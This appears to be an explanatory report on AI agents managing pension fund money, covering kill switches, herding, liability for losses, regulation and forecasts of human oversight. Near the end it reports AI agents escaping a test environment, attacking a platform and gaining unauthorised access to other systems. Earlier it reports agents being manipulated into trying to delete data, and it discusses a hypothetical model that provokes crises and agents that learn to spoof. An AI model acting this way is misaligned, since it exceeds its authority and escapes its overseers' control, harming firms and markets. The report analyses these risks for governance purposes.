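None of these events makes the system sell its holdings. The manager may decide to sell after finding the cause, but a person should make that decision, knowing what the sale will cost. A leveraged fund has less choice because its lenders can force it to sell. The trustees' ban on borrowing gives them time that many of the funds in August 2007 didn't have.

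Like the mandate's protected files, these controls must be out of the agent's reach. The kill switch also shouldn't depend on the same server as the agent, or it may fail when the fund needs it.

### Agents that react alike

By August 2007, people at different firms had separately designed similar strategies. AI agents could make this kind of crowding more common if many of them use the same few language models and data sources. The Bank of England raised this possibility in 2025, warning that firms with similar positions could all have to sell in a crisis because none of them takes account of their collective effect on the market. It also described a more troubling hypothetical case, in which a trading model learns that crises are profitable and acts to make them more likely.

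Agents might also reduce crowding by helping managers offer clients more individual portfolios, and agents that rely on their own information might follow the crowd less than human investors do. Herding also happens without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that a small number of hedge funds following similar strategies had amplified price moves in UK government bonds by reducing their borrowed positions after war broke out in the Middle East earlier that year, though the market kept working.

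Central banks are now trying to measure the risk. According to Bruce (2026), in *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, Breeden told Parliament's Treasury Committee in April 2026 that the Bank of England would test for herding among AI agents, which could amplify a sell-off. The committee had accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach, which the Bank denied. That month, the Bank thought that firms hadn't yet used advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that this could change rapidly.

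*Project Logos* (2026), one of the main experiments, puts agents based on language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, runs it with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The BIS plans to compare these agents with ones that follow simple rules, look for what makes them act alike, see whether they amplify shocks, and test ways of intervening. The project was still under way in June 2026. Its results will depend on how closely the simulated agents resemble real ones, which firms have good commercial reasons to keep secret.

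Breeden asked in June 2026 whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She also asked whether agents' objectives could include public goals such as stability. She raised both as research questions, and the Bank hasn't proposed either as a rule.

Experts who advise the Bank of England and the FCA are divided on kill switches. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion among members from banks, technology firms and universities. One group thought predefined circuit breakers might be appropriate for some of the riskier uses of AI. Another discussed how AI agents could act too quickly for existing kill switches and procedures for alerting senior staff. Some members asked whether AI posed new risks compared with ordinary trading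 algorithms. Others replied that AI can respond differently to the same situation and operates on a larger scale.

Some members also objected that a kill switch could interrupt critical functions, for example by blocking payments across the financial system when it turns off a faulty system. The pension fund faces a smaller version of this problem. If it sells $4 million of bonds every month to pay pensions, and the same system handles both those sales and the share purchases, stopping the system could delay the pensions. The fund can avoid this by giving each function its own switch and keeping a manual way to sell bonds, which staff should practise using.

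The objection is harder to answer for a switch that covers the whole market. RTS 6 requires a firm to know which algorithm sent each of its orders, but an authority that wanted to stop only faulty AI agents would also need to know which algorithms were AI agents and which of those were faulty. If it stopped all AI agents, it would stop buyers as well as sellers. In 2010, individual firms' automatic pauses had the same effect, and some shares briefly had almost no buyers.

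## Assigning responsibility for what a system does

Stopping a faulty system limits the damage, but somebody still has to bear the loss already incurred. Software can't pay compensation or lose a licence, so the loss falls on the people and firms around it.

### One loss, traced back

Suppose the investment committee lets the agent buy shares by itself within the trustees' written limits, but the agent needs the committee's approval to buy more than $5 million of one company. A data vendor wrongly records the machinery maker's one-off gain from selling a factory as ordinary profit, which makes the shares look cheap. The agent places three orders of $4 million each, for a total of 300,000 shares at $40. The manager's checking program compares each order with the threshold but doesn't add the orders together, so the committee never receives a request for approval. Six months later the shares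 trade at $25, the index is unchanged, and the fund has lost $4.5 million.

The mandate let the agent buy the first $5 million without approval, and that part lost about $1.9 million. The other $7 million needed approval and lost about $2.6 million.

| Who | Part in the loss | What they may have to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees | Chose the manager and agreed to let the agent buy | Carelessness in choosing or monitoring the manager |
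| Manager | Ran the agent and the checking program | Breaking the mandate; poor testing of data and software |
| Named executive at the manager | Had charge of automated trading | A regulator's penalty, if she didn't take reasonable steps |
| Model developer | Supplied the language model inside the agent | Whatever its contract promises, usually little |
| Broker | Carried out the three orders | Its own risk limits and supervision, not the fund's mandate |
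| Data vendor | Misrecorded the gain | Breach of contract, usually with capped damages |

The trustees' best claim is against the manager. Investment management agreements commonly limit a manager's liability to negligence, deliberate default and fraud. Using a checking program that can't combine three orders is good evidence of negligence, so the trustees have a fair chance of recovering the $2.6 million if the committee would have refused the larger purchase. To recover the $1.9 million, they would have to show that a careful manager would have caught the vendor's mistake.

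The manager can try to recover the cost from its suppliers, but it will probably get little back. Data vendors and AI companies usually exclude liability for trading losses or cap it at the fees paid over some period. If the data feed costs $150,000 a year and the cap is one year's fees, the most the manager could recover from the vendor is about 3 percent of the loss. The model's developer can argue that the manager decided what the agent was able to buy. Most of the cost therefore stays with the manager, so trustees should check that it has the capital or insurance to pay, and that the insurance doesn't exclude losses caused by AI.

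All these claims depend on records. Without them, the manager could blame the vendor's data for the whole loss while the vendor blamed the agent. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* reports a warning from the cyber security agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that accountability suffers when nobody can see which part of a system made a decision. The manager needs to keep the vendor's original file, the agent's calculation, the three orders and the result of each check, along with the version of every program involved.

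### Care, loyalty and the limits of delegation

Fiduciary duty is an investment manager's legal duty to act with care and loyalty in the client's interest. Trustees owe a similar duty to the members of the pension fund. Courts judge care mainly by what a person did before the loss. A manager who tested the agent properly and checked its data may owe the fund nothing, even if a company the manager bought then failed. Skipping the tests can make a manager liable, even for a purchase that many sensible investors also made.

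This suits slow decisions, because a court doesn't have to wait ten years to find out whether a manager tested a system. It also means the trustees' protection depends largely on documents from the time of the decision, such as test results and the minutes of the meeting at which they let the agent buy on its own.

In the US, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) governs most private-sector pension plans. It allows trustees to appoint an investment manager and generally protects them from liability for the manager's mistakes if they chose it prudently and continue to monitor it. The manager must be a registered adviser, a bank or an insurance company, and must accept in writing that it is a fiduciary. An AI agent can't meet those conditions, so if the trustees licensed one from a software company and ran it themselves, the investment decisions would legally remain theirs. The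 UK's Pensions Act 1995 gives trustees comparable protection if they take reasonable steps to check that their manager has suitable knowledge and experience and is working competently.

A manager can fail in its duty of loyalty without anyone intending it. For example, an agent might learn from the manager's past recommendations to prefer funds on which the manager earns higher fees, which would create a conflict of interest. In 2023 the SEC proposed a specific rule on conflicts that arise from predictive software, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025, so such cases fall under the general duty. The trustees could ask the manager to compare the fees on products the agent recommends with those on similar products it rejects.

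### When somebody knew of the defect

Suppose one of the manager's engineers had reported in March that the checking program didn't add orders together, and the department head had put off the repair until autumn. The fund's loss would be the same, but the case against the manager would be far stronger. The SEC's two best-known actions over long-horizon models were based on defects that people had discovered and failed to deal with.

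The AXA Rosenberg group used a quantitative model to manage share portfolios. In 2007 its programmers connected a new risk model to the software that chose the holdings. Some of the figures passed between the two were in decimals and others in percentages, so the software gave too little weight to certain common risks. An employee found the error in June 2009. According to the SEC's 2011 order, a senior official told colleagues to keep quiet about it and declined to have it fixed immediately. The group corrected the code later in 2009 but did not tell clients until April 2010, after blaming poor results on the market.

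AXA Rosenberg paid $217 million to compensate clients and $25 million as a penalty. Barr Rosenberg, who co-founded the group and co-developed the model, later settled separately for $2.5 million and a lifetime ban from the securities industry. Neither he nor the companies admitted or denied the SEC's findings. The SEC mainly charged that people had concealed the error and misled clients, but it also faulted the group's procedures for checking its code. The error went unnoticed for about two years. That period included the financial crisis, when almost any share portfolio could have done badly for other reasons, so clients who saw only their returns had little chance of finding the error.

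Staff at Two Sigma, a hedge fund firm that trades mostly by computer models, knew by March 2019 that too many people could change the models because they had access to a database holding the settings. The SEC's January 2025 order found that the firm didn't adequately fix this until August 2023. From November 2021, one researcher made unauthorised changes to 14 models. Some funds and accounts earned over $400 million more than they otherwise would have, while others earned about $165 million less.

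Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and agreed to $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC faulted the firm for leaving a known weakness in place and failing to supervise the researcher, and also charged it with violating whistleblower protection rules. Gains in some accounts didn't cancel losses in others, because a manager owes its duty to each client. A pension fund that shares a manager with other clients should therefore ask for its own figures after such an incident, not the firm's total.

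Not looking for defects may not protect a firm from penalties like these. The SEC also faulted AXA Rosenberg's testing procedures, and a manager that never tests would struggle to show that it had taken care. The SEC may choose cases with evidence that the firm knew about a defect because they are easier to prove, so its record doesn't establish that firms escape liability for defects they haven't discovered.

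The dispute between Tyndaris, a Monaco-based investment firm, and its client VWM concerned what Tyndaris had said about K1, an automated trading system. VWM, which belonged to the Hong Kong investor Samathur Li Kin-kan, let Tyndaris use K1 to trade for it. K1 read news and social media and chose trades in US share index futures without human intervention. It lost more than $20 million on one day in February 2018. Tyndaris sued in London for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and VWM counterclaimed for about $23 million, alleging that Tyndaris had exaggerated what K1 could do and how well it had been tested. Tyndaris denied this and said that it had never guaranteed a profit.

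The dispute appears to have ended without a trial judgment, so it sets no precedent on liability for an AI system's trades. But it shows that a client may find it easier to sue over a sales presentation than over a trade. VWM had to prove that it had relied on false statements by Tyndaris, which didn't require proving which calculation inside K1 had gone wrong. The pension fund's trustees should therefore keep the manager's backtests and slides.

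### Supervisors and named executives

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokers in the US. Its Rule 3110 requires each broker to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with the securities laws and FINRA's own rules. The broker must assign every registered employee to a supervisor, but the firm keeps final responsibility for proper supervision. In the example, the rule covers the broker that carried out the three orders. It doesn't cover the manager unless the manager is also a broker, since investment advisers answer to the SEC or to state regulators under other laws.

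An AI agent doesn't fit this structure well because it isn't a registered employee and has no supervisor of its own under the rule. Another FINRA rule partly fills the gap by requiring the people mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing a trading algorithm to register as securities traders. Those people are harder to identify if an agent develops its own strategy from a short instruction.

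FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, treats the existing rules as applying whatever technology a firm uses. It warns that an agent may exceed the authority its user intended, and that long chains of reasoning can make its decisions hard to trace. It says firms should consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track an agent's actions, and how to restrict what it can do. FINRA's suggested practices include storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version was used.

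In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, lists six types of agent that brokers have begun to explore, including one that devises and executes trading strategies. Ruppert adds that agents lack the unwritten knowledge employees have and may be less predictable than ordinary supervision assumes. These observations create no new requirements, so a broker that lets an agent trade has to show that its supervision was reasonable, but has no detailed standard for what is enough.

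At investment advisers, the SEC can also penalise an individual who fails to reasonably supervise another person who breaks the law. The statute protects a supervisor if the firm had sound procedures and she had no reason to think anyone was ignoring them. As worded, the provision applies only if the wrongdoer is a person or company, and an AI agent is neither. The SEC would probably have to act against the firm itself, or show that somebody who built or ran the agent broke the law while under her supervision.

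The UK attaches responsibility to named people more directly. Under its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, an investment firm must give the FCA a statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the FCA can fine or ban her, but it has to prove that she didn't take the steps someone in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. Firms must also certify every year that the staff who approve trading algorithms for use are fit to do so. The regime gives the trustees no claim against the executive, so they would still have to recover the fund's money from the firm.

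A case outside investment management shows how regulators apply the idea of reasonable steps to a system that an executive didn't build. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform built by a company in the same banking group, and many customers couldn't use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620. It faulted him for not getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready, but didn't treat him as the cause of every fault in the software.

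By the same reasoning, the executive in the pension example would have a good defence if she had ordered a test with split orders and received a false report that the program had passed, but a poor one if she had accepted the software company's word that its program enforced the mandate.

### Investment firms and the AI Act in the EU

In the EU, the main duties come from MiFID II, the law on investment services. A firm that manages a client's portfolio must act in the client's best interests and make sure its decisions suit the client's objectives and ability to bear losses. Under a MiFID II regulation, using an automated system doesn't reduce the firm's responsibility for judging suitability. The firm also remains fully responsible for important functions it outsources. In a 2024 statement on AI in services to private investors, ESMA said that a firm's management body is responsible for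 the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them.

The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to AI systems in a list of high-risk uses. The financial uses on the list are judging whether individuals are creditworthy, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. Choosing shares, setting an asset allocation and executing trades aren't on the list. Investing a pension fund's money therefore doesn't by itself make the agent that bought the machinery maker high-risk.

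Article 14, on human oversight, applies only to high-risk systems. It requires developers to design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 14 doesn't oblige a manager to apply these requirements to its investment agent, but the manager could sensibly use them as a checklist.

Managers could still come under the high-risk rules if they use AI to oversee their staff, because the high-risk list includes systems that monitor and evaluate employees' performance. A system used to judge how carefully reviewers checked the agent's proposals could be high-risk even though the agent itself was not.

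Developers of general-purpose AI models have separate duties, including giving technical information to firms that build on their models. That may help the manager test the agent, but it doesn't entitle the pension fund to compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 2026, treats software as a product. But it covers injury, damaged property and lost data suffered by individuals, not purely financial losses such as those from a bad trade.

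### The Financial Stability Board's guidance on agents

The international Financial Stability Board (FSB) published its final guidance on AI on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the guidance's 12 practices. Four concern governance across a whole firm, and eight concern managing AI from risk assessment onwards. The practices are voluntary and have no formal legal force, and firms can adapt them to their size and risks. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the June draft, predicted that they would still influence supervisors. Courts might also use them as evidence of what a careful firm does.

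The June draft of the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) suggested that one or two people approve AI agents' transactions above a certain value. It also suggested defining prohibited actions, keeping an audit trail of agents' transactions, and limiting agents' direct access to payment systems. The final version is stricter about agents. According to CNA, it describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses and calls for firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval.

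The pension fund's loss shows why a trigger should depend on risk, not just on the value of each order. Every order in the example was below $5 million. A trigger based on the fund's total new investment in one company would have stopped the second order, which took the total to $8 million. A trigger for unusual data might have stopped the first, since the machinery maker's profit had jumped without a similar rise in sales.

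DIGIT's guidance also describes a large life insurer whose tests showed that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. The insurer found this during testing, which suggests its controls were effective. The case also makes it harder for another firm to argue later that such behaviour was unforeseeable.

The FSB also removed a phrase from the draft, which had suggested, among many possible steps, that firms adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees" as they use more of them. CNA reports that in the final text, the FSB instead tells firms that "AI agents do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially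 when they receive new tools or prompts.

The change probably matters more for daily management than for liability. Employers generally answer for what employees do in the course of their work, so calling an agent an employee wouldn't have excused the firm. But controls on staff rely on people knowing unwritten rules, fearing dismissal and behaving consistently from week to week. A manager that trusted its share-picking agent because of two good years might overlook a model update that had, in effect, replaced it with a different agent.

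### An agent that a private investor sets up alone

The pension fund can make a claim against a licensed manager. A private investor who connects an AI agent to his brokerage account, as customers of Robinhood and Webull can, often has nobody comparable to claim against. Suppose he gives an agent $20,000 and it loses $5,000 by misreading a company's accounts.

| | Licensed manager's algorithm | Private investor's own agent |
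|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | Client and manager, in a written mandate | The investor, perhaps in one prompt |
| Who must act in the investor's interest | The manager | Often nobody, unless a firm gives him advice in the legal sense |
| Who tests the system | The manager, which may have to prove it | The investor, if anyone tests it for investing |
| Who bears a loss from a faulty decision | The manager, if it was careless | Usually the investor |

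When a customer authorises an agent's connection to his account, his broker can normally treat the agent's orders as the customer's. In the US, a broker must act in a private customer's best interest when it recommends a trade or strategy, but not when it only carries out his instructions. A broker that offers a neutral connection to many agents is in a stronger position than one that promotes a particular agent as a good way to trade. The customer's authorisation would not cover a malfunction of the broker's own software, such as sending an order twice.

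The developer's position is less settled. US law generally treats a person who is paid to advise others about securities as an investment adviser. In 1985 the Supreme Court held in *Lowe v. SEC* that this definition didn't cover the publisher of a genuine newsletter that gave every reader the same advice. An agent that chooses trades for a customer based on his holdings is much less like a newsletter. But a company that sells a general-purpose model has a better argument that it isn't an adviser than one that advertises an investing agent, because the customer decided to use the model for trading and wrote its instructions.

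Similar uncertainty affects futures, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates in the US. In October 2026 its chair raised questions about registration and liability for AI agents. Existing law generally requires people to register if they are paid to advise others on trading futures, but it exempts some who neither direct clients' accounts nor tailor advice to particular clients. A company that sends identical signals to all its subscribers could qualify for that exemption, but one whose agent trades in customers' accounts would find it harder to qualify. A person who runs an agent only on his own money isn't advising anyone else, so requiring him to register would need a new justification.

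US law bans spoofing, which is placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can trade against them. If an agent learned to spoof, an investor who didn't know about it would have a good argument that he lacked the necessary intention. That argument would be weaker if the broker had warned him and he had left the agent running. Regulators could instead require anyone who connects an agent to take reasonable care over it, but most private investors can't examine a model's behaviour in any depth.

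Making developers pay for every loss could also lead them to raise prices or block trading. If a customer pays $240 a year for a general-purpose model and has a 5 percent yearly chance of a $5,000 claim, the expected cost of claims is $250 a year, more than the subscription. It seems fairer to assign each duty to the company best able to meet it. The broker can cap the money an agent can reach, as Robinhood does with its separate accounts, and a developer that markets an agent for investing can test it for that purpose. The investor would still bear the ordinary risk of losing money in the market.

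### Blame without control

Naming a responsible person can give a firm somebody to blame without improving oversight as intended. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the passengers. She argues that the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which he or she had little control. This could easily happen to the reviewer who gets five minutes to check each of the agent's proposals.

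The philosopher Andreas Matthias took the objection further in 2004. He argued that if a machine learns from experience, its maker and its operator may both be unable to predict what it will do, so it can be unfair to hold either responsible for a particular action. An executive at the firm managing the pension fund, for example, couldn't have predicted that the agent would place three orders of $4 million instead of one of $12 million.

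She didn't need to predict it in order to prevent the loss, because a program that added orders together would have stopped the purchase however the agent divided it. Law can reasonably hold people responsible for the limits they put around a system even when they can't foresee its individual choices. This is also the basis of the reply that liability makes firms build controls. A manager has a financial reason to add a control if

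*s* × *r* × *L* > *k*

where *s* is the share of the loss that the manager must bear, *r* is the reduction in the yearly chance of the loss, *L* is the size of the loss and *k* is the yearly cost of the control. Suppose a better checking program costs $50,000 a year and cuts the chance of losing $4.5 million from 4 percent to 1 percent. It saves an average of $135,000 a year. A manager that bears the whole loss will want it. If the contract leaves the manager with only a quarter of the loss, its own saving is about $34,000, and it has no financial reason to pay for the program, even though the fund and the manager together would gain from it.

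The calculation supports making the firm liable, since the firm controls the budget, and making individuals liable only if they can change what the firm does. In its June draft, the FSB said that people overseeing AI need "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". A reviewer whose pay depends on clearing 100 proposals a day lacks the incentive to intervene, and often lacks the authority to halt the agent, so threatening her with a fine won't produce a better checking program.

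The evidence that personal liability works is suggestive at best. When the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority reviewed the senior managers regime in 2020, a large majority of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour, but they were answering their own regulator. Liability can also produce paperwork that protects executives without protecting clients, or lead firms to avoid a useful system because nobody wants to be accountable for it.

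The incentive is weaker still when a decision takes years to show results, because an executive who lets an agent change the asset allocation may have retired before anyone can judge the outcome. Regulators and trustees can hold her to account sooner if her duties concern things they can check now, such as whether she ordered tests, limited what the agent could change and acted on reports of defects. AXA Rosenberg's clients were told of a defect about ten months after it was discovered. The pension fund's contract could require the manager to report any material defect within five working days of discovering it, whether or not it has yet cost money.

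The objection is therefore strong against blaming reviewers, but much weaker against naming an executive who controls the system's budget, limits and launch. Trustees can find out which kind of person a manager has named by asking that person to switch the agent off during a planned drill. If she first needs permission from the head of trading, the manager should give her the authority to switch it off herself or name the head of trading instead.

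## Estimating how long people will stay in the loop

A forecast that people will leave the loop by a certain year is of little use unless it names the task they will stop doing. An executive can keep the power to switch an agent off without approving what it buys. For example, a pension fund's manager could stop reviewing an agent's share purchases next year and still have somebody in charge of the agent in 2050.

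| Task | What people usually do in late 2026 | What would move them out |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Leave single orders to software, watch the whole order, negotiate very large or unusual trades | More electronic trading and better price data in the remaining markets |
| Position sizing | Approve an agent's proposals; only monitor fixed-rule strategies | Low, measured error rates, and limits that a separate program enforces |
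| Strategy selection | Approve | Clients who accept good testing in place of a long record |
| Strategic asset allocation | Decide, using material that AI may prepare | Trustees who come to treat an agent's draft as the default |
| Setting objectives | Decide | Very little, since the objectives belong to the clients |
| Answering to clients | Explain results and accept responsibility | Good software for routine questions; for responsibility, a change in the law |

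### Two claims that only seem to conflict

*Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders expect to keep their jobs for some time because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders know the work better than most forecasters do, but their stake in the outcome may bias their predictions.

In June 2026 Breeden told a central banking conference that it was "unlikely to be realistic" to have a person approve everything an agent does. She could still be right even if traders keep their jobs until 2040, because they might approve almost nothing. The pension fund's trader already watches 250 small orders go out without approving any of them.

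Breeden said that regulators hadn't designed the existing frameworks for autonomous agents and that more sophisticated ones may be needed. She didn't argue for leaving agents unsupervised, and Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, took her remarks as a sign of a possible shift towards AI-specific rules. Breeden's job is to look for threats to the financial system, so she has to prepare for rapid change that may not come.

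Several banks and insurers had already made a similar point at the Bank of England's roundtables in late 2025. They wanted risk managers to put more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails, because nobody could fully trace how the most complex models reach their outputs. In June 2026, members of the Bank's AI consortium suggested more use of wargaming (rehearsing failures in a simulation) where a human in the loop isn't practical. These firms pay for human approval, so they would save money if regulators asked for less of it.

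Employers have a similar interest. *AI could shrink trader roles*, a Risk.net article, quotes one person asking whether firms will soon replace ten traders with "eight agents, one AI engineer and one risk manager". That would eliminate eight of the ten jobs but keep a person on the loop. DekaBank and BNP Paribas's asset management arm named hedging, bond markets and the management of risk positions as areas ready for this kind of change.

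### Will AI-managed funds follow index funds?

Tal Schwartz, whose company sells the AI-managed fund HIAI, expects such funds to become a standard option in every portfolio, as index funds did. He gave The Daily Upside no date, but his comparison suggests the change would be slow. The first index fund for ordinary US investors opened in 1976, and index funds didn't overtake actively managed funds in total assets until about the end of 2023. The case for index funds was also easier to make, because investors could see the low fees before buying, whereas it can take decades of returns to show that an AI manager has skill.

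Don Cody, a money manager whose business, like Schwartz's, depends on how long people stay involved, told The Daily Upside that AI changes the hours spent on research but leaves investment judgement to people. He expects it to be "a while" before firms hand decisions over to AI completely.

Gong, an academic at University College London, expects agents in portfolio management to remain co-pilots in the near term, mainly because of fiduciary duty. In the paper, Gong rates the likely autonomy of agents as "low to medium" in portfolio management and "medium in narrow mandates" in trading. Gong proposes that firms decide what to delegate based on a decision's size, reversibility and legal consequences. These criteria are sensible, but reversibility is a poor guide for asset allocation. The trustees could undo their $50 million move from bonds to shares within days, but they won't have good evidence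 for years about whether they should.

In his Institutional Investor article *Eighteen Months ago, I Wrote About How AI Agents Could Be Used*, Angelo Calvello calls the preference for co-pilots a choice rather than a necessity. He cites Miró Mitev, founder of the Swiss firm Smart Wealth Asset Management. In the 2000s, Mitev's team at a European industrial group built a system that forecast prices and managed money for the group's pension fund. No one intervened when the system made decisions. Calvello advises Smart Wealth but says he is unpaid and has no financial interest in it.

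If his account is accurate, institutions have had the technology for about twenty years to invest a pension portfolio without approving each decision. Few seem to have used it. That supports Calvello's claim that firms had a choice, but they may have had good reasons for their choice, such as a lack of convincing evidence that these systems invest better than people.

### What the dated forecasts measure

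Speakers at a Bloomberg event in October 2026 stressed the importance of having a human in the loop. Bowie (2026), in *AI assistants for human overseers?*, asked how long that would last. Industry surveys give dates for wider use of AI but don't answer his question.

Traders surveyed by J.P. Morgan, which sells electronic trading services, expect electronic channels to account for 70 percent of their trading in 2027 (*10th Annual eTrading Survey Results*, 2026). A person can still make every decision in an electronic trade, so this doesn't mean that 70 percent of trading will happen without human decisions.

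In a March 2026 survey of 178 fund executives, 58 percent expected AI to bring major or transformative change within a year to systems that propose actions such as rebalancing a portfolio. FNArena's *AI To Transform Asset Management* (2026) reports that the survey was for Clearwater Analytics, which sells software to firms like theirs. Someone still has to approve the actions these systems propose. Only 56 percent of the executives thought their firm's data was accurate, which is a good reason to keep that person for now.

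Other research by Clearwater found that 61 percent of asset managers expect AI to make their jobs more secure, according to Investment Week's *Majority of asset managers believe AI will enhance job security* (2026). Managers who are right about their own prospects can still be too optimistic about their department's, since those who learn to direct agents may replace colleagues who don't.

Expectations can also change quickly. Opalesque (2026) reports that 58 percent of managers surveyed by AIMA, a trade body for hedge funds and similar firms, expected generative AI to play a greater part in investment decisions and related work over the next year, up from 20 percent a year earlier. Cooley's *How Institutional Investors Are Using AI for Investment Decisions* summarises a survey for the Center for Audit Quality in which 83 percent of institutional investors expected to use more AI in investment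 research over the next two years.

A survey about human involvement would need a more precise question, such as "In what year will half of all managers with over $10 billion let an agent invest 1 percent of a client's portfolio without anyone approving it first?" Researchers could later check the answers against the managers' mandates.

### Cost, speed and competition

The cost of approval gives firms a strong reason to remove people from frequent decisions. Reviewing all 400 of the agent's daily proposals at $10 each costs about $1 million a year. An allocation review every three years averages $7,000 a year if seven trustees each spend two days on it and their time is worth $1,500 a day, and few funds would give up control of a $1 billion portfolio to save that amount.

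Speed has a similar effect. A good share price can disappear while a reviewer reads a proposed trade, but trustees can usually wait until their next meeting to decide on strategy.

Better models reduce the benefit of approval because they leave fewer errors to find. In the earlier example, reviewing a $2 million purchase costs $129, and reviewers catch half of the errors, each of which would cost $40,000. Approval therefore breaks even at an error rate of $129 / (0.5 × $40,000), or about 0.65 percent. If the agent's error rate starts at the assumed 1 percent and halves every year, approval starts to cost more than it saves in less than eight months. If the rate halves every three years, this takes just under two years.

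Making the trade larger barely changes the result. Losses from errors grow with the trade, but so do the costs of delay and of refusing good trades, so the break-even rate never falls below about 0.6 percent. A rule that people must approve large trades may therefore lose its economic justification soon after the agent improves.

The risk of rare disasters could justify human approval for longer. If one proposal in 10,000 contained an error that would cost half the purchase, or $1 million, and reviewers caught half of these errors, approval would be worth another $50 per proposal. The break-even error rate for ordinary mistakes would then fall to about 0.4 percent. But a program that blocks extreme orders might catch many of these errors more cheaply than a person could.

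Competition has put less pressure on firms to adopt AI than the sellers of AI funds suggest. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) summarises research by Shuang Chen, Clemens Sialm and David Xu, who looked for AI techniques in the strategy descriptions of 7,896 US hedge funds. The AI-driven funds beat the others by about 0.5 percentage points a month before 2017, but had no detectable advantage afterwards. They held only about $12 billion in 2024. The result doesn't show what happens when people stop approving trades, because an AI-driven fund can still have a person approve them.

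Clients could also create competitive pressure by moving their money. In AIMA's survey, 60 percent of institutional investors said they would be more likely to invest in a hedge fund that spent a meaningful amount on generative AI. But Chen and colleagues found no evidence that AI disclosures alone, without demonstrated returns, had led investors to put extra money into funds. Their data end in 2024, so investors may have changed their behaviour since, but for now that behaviour is better evidence than survey answers.

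### Reasons to keep people

When feedback is slow, neither an agent nor the trustees can quickly prove that they choose strategies or allocations well. Without that evidence, these decisions tend to stay with whoever already makes them, currently the trustees, so slow feedback is usually an argument for keeping people in the loop. A new fund that starts with an agent in charge would find it just as hard to show that it needs people.

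The law generally requires a firm or a person to answer for an investment decision, but it seldom requires someone to approve each trade. If regulators follow Breeden and write rules for autonomous agents, those rules could even lead firms to drop human approval sooner by stating which controls they may use instead.

Clients can require more human oversight than the law does. AIMA's *Front‑office Gen AI adoption shifts from ‘if’ to ‘when’* reports that 29 percent of investors ask specific questions about generative AI when they examine a fund, and another 29 percent expected to start within the year. A pension fund can require human approval in its contract, and the manager then has to provide it even when it costs more than it saves.

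Mercer's *An AI-driven future for asset management requires a different kind of trust* says that humans must remain in the loop today and predicts that AI will support people rather than fully replace them. Mercer sells advice to institutions, and personal trust is part of what they pay for. But the article notes that automated tools have begun to supervise work that people once managed. If one system proposes purchases and another checks them, a person may supervise only the second system.

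The hedge fund research weakens the argument that people should stay in the loop because automated systems might fail at the same time. Returns were less correlated between AI-driven funds (0.021 on average) than between other funds in the same category of strategy (0.124). But the AI-driven funds were few and small, and agents that run on the same few language models might behave more similarly.

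Human managers also sell at the same time. Hindustan Times' *Lessons from a miserable month for hedge funds* describes funds that divide their money among many independent teams. Many of these funds make a team start selling after it loses 5 percent, and may close it after 7.5 percent. In October 2026, falling technology shares and other shocks forced teams to sell together, even though people were in charge, because each team was following its own loss limit. A reviewer at one firm can't see what other firms are about to sell, so regulators worried about this risk have more reason to require market-wide controls than approval inside each firm.

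The AI incidents of 2026 have had a more immediate effect. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to ČT24's *Banky se obávají AI agentů. I svých vlastních*, Anthropic also disclosed four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had reached three companies' systems during a security evaluation.

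Reuters' *米大手銀行、AIエージェントの暴走防止で管理強化 OpenAI事案を受け* reports that several US banks responded by tightening controls on their own agents. They limited how long agents can work and which systems they can reach, reviewed their kill switches and started looking for ways to detect an agent using an employee's credentials. They also became more cautious about adopting the newest models. Most of these measures strengthen monitoring without requiring anyone to approve each action.

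More capable models could therefore give reviewers less to do by making fewer mistakes. But if they are also better at getting around restrictions, the firm needs stronger limits and closer monitoring.

### A long task is not a long investment horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. For software tasks, according to METR figures cited by Breeden, this length doubled about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months by 2024.

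Suppose an agent can now complete tasks that take a person two working days, or 16 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, roughly 125 times as long. Reaching that length would take seven doublings, which is 28 months at the faster pace and just over four years at the slower one.

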